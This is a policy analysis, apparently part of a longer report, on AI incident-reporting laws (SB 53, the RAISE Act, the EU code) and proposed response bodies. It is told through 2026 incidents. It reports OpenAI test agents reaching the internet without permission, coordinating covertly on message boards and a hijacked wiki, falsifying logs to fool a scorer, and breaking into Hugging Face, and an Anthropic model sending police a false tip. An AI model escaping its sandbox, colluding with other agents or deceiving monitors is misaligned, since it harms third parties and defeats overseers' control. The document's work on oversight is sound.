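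The two states adopted these limits well into the pandemic, when legislators already knew which powers they disliked. A limit drafted in advance doesn't have support from legislators with such specific objections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites both states in arguing that legislatures should set limits before a crisis, including for emergencies involving AI. Kentucky's experience supports writing the limit early, but also suggests checking which other statutes a governor could use on day 31 and who would have standing to sue.

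## AI incidents of 2026 and the deadlines that applied to them

A company may not know for weeks that its AI model has broken into someone else's computers, whereas a governor who wants to prolong an emergency knows that there is one. The legal deadlines for reporting such incidents start only when the company finds out.

### The rules on paper in July 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according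 to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The law's definitions, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
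2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

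In the first three cases, the reporting deadline starts running only after harm has occurred. The 24-hour rule therefore adds little, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to injure someone for the first time, this law would not require the developer to report the danger unless the model had also deceived the developer.

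New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force during the July break-in.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific time limits for these reports. The two shortest limits in the table below come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

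| Rule | Event | Time allowed for the first report | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53 | The same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | No |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes, for signatories |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes, for signatories |
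| EU code | Death | 10 days | Yes, for signatories |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes, for signatories |

Signatories must also submit an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code's glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures. A company that is slow to adopt them therefore postpones its final deadline, much as an American space-flight commission would continue to exist until it finished its report.

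### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using large numbers of agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and their search for a way to cheat took them into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

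Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the first and last hostile actions come from Hugging Face's logs, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
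| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents get back online |
| 9 July | First hostile action against Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
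| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

The start date depends on what counts as the attack. OpenAI's outside investigators date it to 11 July, when agents began to join in large numbers.

Hugging Face shut the agents out within five days without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system was behind the intrusion and that the company had reported it to law enforcement, but the company could not name the model. OpenAI did not get an alert until ten days after the first hostile action, and it took one more day to work out that its own agents were responsible. The agents were active inside OpenAI's own network for the last six of those ten days.

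OpenAI told the victim and the public two days after the alert, which would have met every limit in the table except the 24-hour one. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would notify the services' owners directly.

The weak point was the 54 days between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert of 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed something within days of that first access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. SB 53 doesn't define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the team's observation in late May had counted, and the event had been reportable, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around 10 June, about four weeks before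 the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter deadline. When one of its monitoring systems raises a severe alert about a model, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This deadline is in keeping with how quickly such incidents unfold. The whole attack on Hugging Face took about four and a half days, less than a third of California's 15-day reporting period.

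### An investigation by invitation

No law required anyone outside OpenAI to find out what had happened. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation at the start.

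The report came out 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, even though nobody had planned for it. That is not much longer than the 30 days air accident investigators have for a preliminary report. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

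OpenAI set the scope of the work. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs of late May and the six days during which OpenAI failed to notice agents in its own network. It also excluded the company's investigation and planned fixes. The only account of why detection took so long is therefore OpenAI's. The company is fairly frank in it, admitting that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but nobody independent has checked the account.

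OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. They stand by their conclusions but say the worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

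OpenAI let the researchers come back twice when they asked for more data, and it could have refused to let them in at all. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the large companies' agents, such as escaping from a test or making up results. A reader who commented on the copy posted to the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation once an incident passes a set severity.

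### Why the California law did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported on 9 September that, according to state officials, the break-in had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. The officials were clearly right about three of the law's four categories, because nobody died or was injured and the known damage, mostly stolen data and credentials and cleanup costs, was far below $1 billion.

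The fourth category, deception, comes closer to applying. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the law's exception for tests may not have covered this behaviour. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is arguably not the same as the developer's monitoring. Someone would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which sounds much like that conclusion, but the statute leaves the first judgement to the company that would have to file the report. If the company wrongly decides not to file, the state receives no report, just as if there had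 been no incident.

(The state does have another way to hear of an incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the emergency office's page for the law, links to a portal where members of the public can also file reports. Large developers must use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.)

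Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the narrow threshold on Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed that earlier bill. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would help more than a shorter reporting period, because OpenAI had trouble noticing the incident in the first place.

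There were also congressional inquiries, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state could sue even though its own law had not required OpenAI to report the event, because a lawsuit doesn't depend on the reporting threshold. But the suit came 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure and can only assign responsibility for what the agents did.

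### What Brussels received

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It may not have had to. The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and ties the duty to report to market access, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page, because that model was apparently already in use outside the company.

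A second test of the EU rules began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki. They passed messages to one another on it for two months, in about 18,000 posts, and outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported that the European Commission had received a report but would not say when.

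TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats that missing date as the decisive issue, because the law requires a report without undue delay and OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly. It isn't clear that any of the code's fixed deadlines applied. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the event doesn't fit well into either the five-day or the 15-day category. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has announced no action against OpenAI over the wiki.

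California required no report on one of the two incidents, and outsiders can't tell whether the European report on the other was late. The public did not learn of recent incidents through the reporting laws. GovAI observes that the news came from companies' own announcements, victims, government testers and independent researchers.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

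The complaint covers two delays. The first, from the event to its detection, took up most of the time. The second, from detection to notice, seems to have lasted a week or two. A third interval runs from notice to remedy, which here means the police discarding the lead and Anthropic making sure its models don't send another.

Legal deadlines usually govern only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In an example with invented dates, the model sent the false tip on 15 July, and Anthropic detected it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October. The police would have had a false lead for 82 days, yet under a rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, Anthropic would have been five days early. If it had used all 15 days, the total would have been 87. New York's three-day limit would have cut that to 75, a reduction of only about 14 per cent, because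 72 of the days passed before anybody at Anthropic knew.

(SB 53 would not have covered the tip in any case, and its ordinary reports go to the state's emergency office in California. The people who needed to hear about this one were detectives in Pennsylvania.)

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies an incentive to look less, because the fewer incidents they discover, the fewer they have to report. Most of the outbreak studies also found detection weaker than notification, but an AI developer has an advantage over a health ministry because it owns the computers that run its models and can record what the models do. A legislature could reasonably require the developer to check those records within a set time.

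OpenAI's experience suggests that this would help. It already had systems that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for the July tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

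None of these laws sets a fixed limit on the third interval, the time taken to remedy the problem. Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerabilities in its systems before OpenAI called. OpenAI's remedies were taking much longer, and on 26 August, 36 days after it gave notice, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. A legal deadline for the remedy would be hard to write well, because it might push a company to restart too soon. It might work better to forbid a company to resume until someone has tested the repair. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 8 July and restarted its tests, the agents were back online the same day.

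### Washington's autumn

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Within days Anthropic disclosed the police tip and several other incidents, including 20 incomplete visa applications that a model had filed on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer.

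The task force's demand for immediate reporting isn't legally binding, because the task force only advises. It is reportedly considering a legal duty to report security breaches, which suggests that companies don't already have one. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The demand doesn't specify how many days "immediately" allows, and until the process exists, a company can't be sure whom to call.

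The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if they run from its charter, or on 1 February if they run from the announcement. The later date is the better reading because the charter is the formal start. There is also an extension clause. If the task force uses it openly, it could report in March and still say that it had followed its rules, but the deadline would have held only in the weaker sense.

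The day after that first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit or oversee it. The definition includes events that harm no one outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider tricking the model.

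This trigger is far wider than California's. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met it, and the unauthorised internet access in May probably would have too. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance is voluntary. It sets up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and recommends that companies preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

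Hoefer welcomes the guidance because a collection of reports can reveal a pattern where a company that saw only one incident would dismiss it as a freak event. Near misses are especially valuable because they show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. The main difficulty, which he also sees, is that a candid report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors a record of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. He made the point on 3 November, and California sued OpenAI 13 days later. A company lawyer who knows about the guidance and the lawsuit will probably advise writing less down. GovAI proposes a trial of legal protection for companies that report early.

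The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has the nearest dates. They fall among several others of very different legal force:

| Date | What is due | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire external auditors | Nobody; the pledge is voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's 72-hour rule takes effect | Frontier developers, by law |
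| 1 January 2027 | California's first annual report on critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office, by law |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies have minimum internal standards | Nobody; the pledge is voluntary |
| 1 or 12 February 2027 | The task force finishes its work | The task force, which has an extension clause |

A voluntary deadline can still put pressure on a company, particularly if it made the promise alongside a president and five competitors. A requirement to hire an auditor by 31 December is also easy to verify, unlike a requirement to act "without undue delay". But the Accord's dates only cover preparation, so a company could meet both and then take as long as it liked to report an escape in February.

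California's annual report, listed in State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a firm date but may contain little. The law requires anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, and the state does not consider the year's best-known AI incident to be one of these. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support, as a first step, its approach of trusting companies to manage risks while giving the government ways to check. They want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

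The state deadlines could also disappear. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties. A single national rule would be simpler for everybody, but *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the state laws would stay displaced even if a court struck down the federal duties, which would leave no American deadline of this kind. SB 53 already has a safer mechanism. It lets California's emergency office accept a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and requires the office to withdraw that acceptance if it no longer is.

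### An order without a new body

In June 2026, a month before the break-in, the US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic at short notice. It used powers it already had, so it didn't have to set up a commission, appoint members or wait for a readiness date.

Export controls are quick because a permanent office in the Commerce Department runs them every day. The office can send a single company a letter requiring a licence to export a particular product, and the requirement can take effect that day. It sent the chipmaker Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, covering exports of its most advanced chips to China. Congress has also sped up these decisions by exempting them from the usual rules on public comment and from much of the ordinary court review.

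An order issued that quickly may take effect before the company has a chance to argue against it. Export orders are also narrow. They can stop a company from sending a model or a chip abroad, but they don't establish why an agent misbehaved, and they would have been of little use in July, when one American company's agents were attacking another's servers. A government can act in a day with the powers it already has if those powers fit the emergency.

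## Proposals for standing AI incident-response bodies

No American agency had a power that suited the break-in at Hugging Face as well as export controls had suited the Anthropic case. For two years, researchers had been proposing bodies to fill this gap, and members of Congress have since introduced several bills of their own.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers in a commercial data centre. This scenario is a good test of whether each proposal specifies who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom it would have to consult, and what legal power it would use to stop the model. A proposal that leaves these questions open may still make a good case for having a body, but it isn't detailed enough to set one up.

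### Bodies that would act during an emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for the United States, recommends an AI Emergency Response Unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers when something went wrong. It also recommends regular interviews of AI company employees, a hotline, emergency drills, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as the nuclear regulator stations them at power plants.

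In one of the proposal's scenarios, a company's new model has made AI research ten times as fast, and a few employees think it is becoming a threat to national security. They might warn the government, but they don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. The hotline is a cheap remedy for that. The proposal is weaker on what happens after the call, because its ten recommendations give the unit no power to stop anything and leave the "red lines" that would activate the unit to later plans.

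*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks didn't agree on one either. The study recommends that governments and developers settle on a common definition and that developers hold regular exercises. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

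*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an answer to the threshold problem. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. For example, a developer might claim that the system can't help someone without cybersecurity training to find and exploit a software flaw. If an untrained customer then used the system to get into a hospital's network, the developer would have to report an incident even if the hospital lost nothing.

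The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery at the latest. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment, examine the model and its documentation, and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness. Ortega borrows these steps from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The problem is that the developer writes the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. Somebody would have to read the cases critically before any emergency, and Ortega doesn't say which agency would do this.

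The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Fines would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

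The bill sets a much higher threshold for government orders than for reporting. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. But the Secretary could issue an order only against a danger about as large as those California's law calls catastrophic, such as 50 deaths in a single incident. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let the government make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

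The process for turning a report into an order is also incomplete. Reports would go to a new under secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. Only the licensed organisations that check the largest developers, about five companies, would have to refer a danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Anthropic has lobbied for a bill with a similar threshold and an extra step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator would alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would not create any power to stop a model. Developers would have seven days to report an incident, and Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran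 introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

### What a response body would need to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer this without predicting which emergency will come. They considered four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. For each government action, they then asked whether it would apply, whether officials could carry it out in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

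Coordinating institutions was useful in more scenarios than almost any other action, but decisive in only 4 per cent. Restricting a model's deployment was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share of any action. If these results hold, a unit that only coordinates and alerts, like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed, would be useful in most emergencies but would rarely resolve one.

Loss of control was the most demanding threat. Some scenarios needed 12 of the 13 actions that the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them. A government with an independent 90 per cent chance of carrying out each action would carry out all 12 only 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12). The ratings are provisional. The researchers made them themselves, rated each action at most twice and covered only 13 of 65 actions, so the order of the results is more believable than the percentages.

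China has gone further than most countries in including AI incidents in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that set four levels of incident severity and cover prevention through recovery.

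*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that prevention is the weak part of China's preparedness. It proposes that regulators make developers commit in advance to specific precautions they would take once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. It compares these precautions to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Prevention is a sensible priority for a country that already has an emergency system, but the proposal does not settle who would order a shutdown if the precautions failed.

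### Bodies that would investigate afterwards

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued for a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened at OpenAI, and that the only outsiders who had looked into it did so with the company's consent.

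The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open a case only on "clear triggers", would have to investigate only that incident and would keep some information confidential. The proposal doesn't specify what the triggers would be or how long an investigation could take. A trigger like California's would have kept the investigator out of the case that prompted the proposal.

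GovAI is more specific about what an investigation needs. Two of its seven recommendations would extend the duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Three concern evidence: independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must keep, and reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner. The other two are the trial of legal protection for early reports and a requirement that developers plan repairs, with someone checking that developers carry out the repairs and share the lessons.

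Tracing the agent to its owner would also have helped during the emergency. With a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI instead of waiting to hear from it.

Two House members, Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would open a review by majority vote, identify root causes and recommend changes. The board could not regulate anyone or assign liability. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the bill came during a run of technology outages, so the outages may have prompted it as much as rogue agents did.

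The board would resemble the dismissed Cyber Safety Review Board, but would be established by statute. Choosing cases by majority vote is reasonable, but it works poorly when an investigation needs to start urgently.

Several groups have asked for a simpler system that collects incident reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed in 2024 that the UK government use incident reports to coordinate urgent responses and then investigate causes. In the United States, The Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

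A database is cheap and can reveal patterns, but it can't replace an investigation. The private AI Incident Database has collected roughly 1,600 cases since 2020. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports finding none that anyone with legal power to demand answers had investigated.

Who collects the incident reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and treats whether a regulator should collect them as one of the main design questions. In American aviation, NASA runs the confidential reporting system, so pilots can admit mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. The FRONTIER Act would send AI reports to the department that could suspend a model, which may make companies less candid.

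### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, argues that governments are unlikely to agree on much before a serious AI crisis. The United States and China each want an advantage, and international institutions can't force either to do anything. The paper therefore recommends preparing treaty texts in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt the texts quickly when a crisis makes them willing to.

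Preparing emergency rules in advance has worked before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted conventions on early warning and on emergency assistance. Five months is very fast for treaties, and the drafters had a head start from guidelines the agency had published on both subjects in the previous two years. But the early-warning convention requires a country to notify others "forthwith" and doesn't set a limit in hours. A text that many governments can agree on quickly will probably be vague about deadlines.

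Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to have a formal mandate to respond during a crisis, and enough funding to do so. The institutes already exist, so this would take less time than founding a new agency. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to define in advance what would trigger their emergency decisions, and to set up direct lines between experts in rival countries.

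*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event go straight to the top level even if nobody has been harmed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control of a model. The remaining criteria include severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

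The researchers applied these criteria on paper to ten real and constructed incidents. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". A case of state-sponsored hackers using AI went straight to "escalate". A mass of fake sexual images reached "escalate" only after the researchers counted related incidents together, because each image alone fell below the threshold. Current laws mostly lack a rule for counting related incidents together, as they assess incidents one at a time.

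The other results are less reassuring. The test's loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, led only to an alert. The criteria excluded a case in which someone failed to pass on a credible warning. That may be right for an international body, but OpenAI had the same kind of failure in the weeks before the July attack. The same team wrote the criteria and chose the incidents, and nobody knows the correct answer for each case, so the exercise is better for finding gaps in the criteria than for showing that they work.

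Few countries could supply such a system with reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used only public information, so a country with a good but secret system would score badly.

### What the proposals leave open

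| Proposal | Who starts it | Trigger | Time limit | Powers and staff | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Not specified | Left to later plans | Not specified | Forecasts, coordinates, alerts; hotline and inspectors; numbers not specified | Not specified |
| Ortega | Developer, by reporting | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours to report | Containment, investigation, compulsory fixes; agency not named | Not specified |
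| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer reports; Secretary of Commerce issues orders | Loss of control, among others, for a report; imminent catastrophe for an order | 72 hours to report; none for an order | Can suspend a model; no subpoenas, no budget | Orders last 45 or 90 days, renewable |
| LawAI, investigator | Not specified | "Clear triggers", not defined | Not specified | Compels evidence; own staff and outside experts | Not specified |
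| GovAI | Developer, by reporting | Serious incidents and near misses | Not specified | Independent investigators; checks on repairs | Not specified |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Governments | To be defined in advance | Not specified | Safety institutes with a crisis mandate and funding | Not specified |

Most of the time limits apply to companies. None of the six proposals sets a deadline for the public body to act on a report, or a date by which the body must be ready. This is understandable in a research paper, whose writers want to make the case for a body before they discuss its deadlines, but it is a fault in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could report on time to an office that has no staff to read the report.

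### The July breach under these proposals

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. The deadline for notice would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the problem, which could mean the team's observation in late May, the security incident of 5 July over a failed internal service, or the alert of 19 July. The table assumes that each proposal had been in force and its trigger had been met.

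| Date of discovery | Ortega, 24 hours | FRONTIER Act, 72 hours | Moran's bill, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May, the latest that "late May" allows | 1 June | 3 June | 7 June |
| 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 12 July |
| 19 July | 20 July | 22 July | 26 July |

In this case, a definition of discovery would have made more difference than the number of hours allowed for reporting, which legislators have argued about a good deal. Every rule would have produced a report at least a month before the attack if discovery means the observation in May, and at least a week too late if it means the alert in July. The choice between 24 hours and seven days matters only if discovery means the middle date, in which case the two faster rules would have produced reports before the attack and the slowest would have produced one during it.

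The triggers would have given mixed results. Ortega's regime covers only publicly released systems, so the breach would have counted only if it weakened a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the only model involved that was already in public use. Ortega accepts that developers could also write such cases for internal systems, and that extension looks necessary after July.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger fits the events of May better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, written by a non-lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and calls for the bill to say so explicitly. Moran's bill covers attempts to evade human oversight, but only by models that Commerce has designated. GovAI's wider reporting duty would have covered the May events as a near miss during testing.

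If a report had reached Washington by 8 July, the day OpenAI restored the failed service, the useful response would have been to delay the restart until someone had checked the repair. Ortega's agency might have been able to do this under its power to coordinate containment. The Secretary of Commerce could not have done so under the FRONTIER Act, because nobody could honestly have found that the failure of an internal service posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

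This also assumes that the report would have been useful. The people handling the incident of 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board, so they might have described an ordinary outage. The resident inspector that Wasil and colleagues proposed is the best remedy, since an inspector doesn't have to wait for managers to recognise the problem. An inspector who talked to the right team in late May would have had more than five weeks to raise the alarm. It is unclear whether one inspector in a large company would have found that team.

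An NTSB-style investigator would have arrived after the attack. Under the 30-day rule for air accidents, counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, its preliminary report would have been due on 20 August, only six days before METR and OpenAI published theirs. The larger gain would have been in scope, because OpenAI could not have stopped an investigator with subpoena power from examining the weeks it left out of METR's inquiry.

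### Events that outrun a committee

The most obvious objection to all these bodies is that they would be too slow. The July attack could well have been over before a board assembled a majority.

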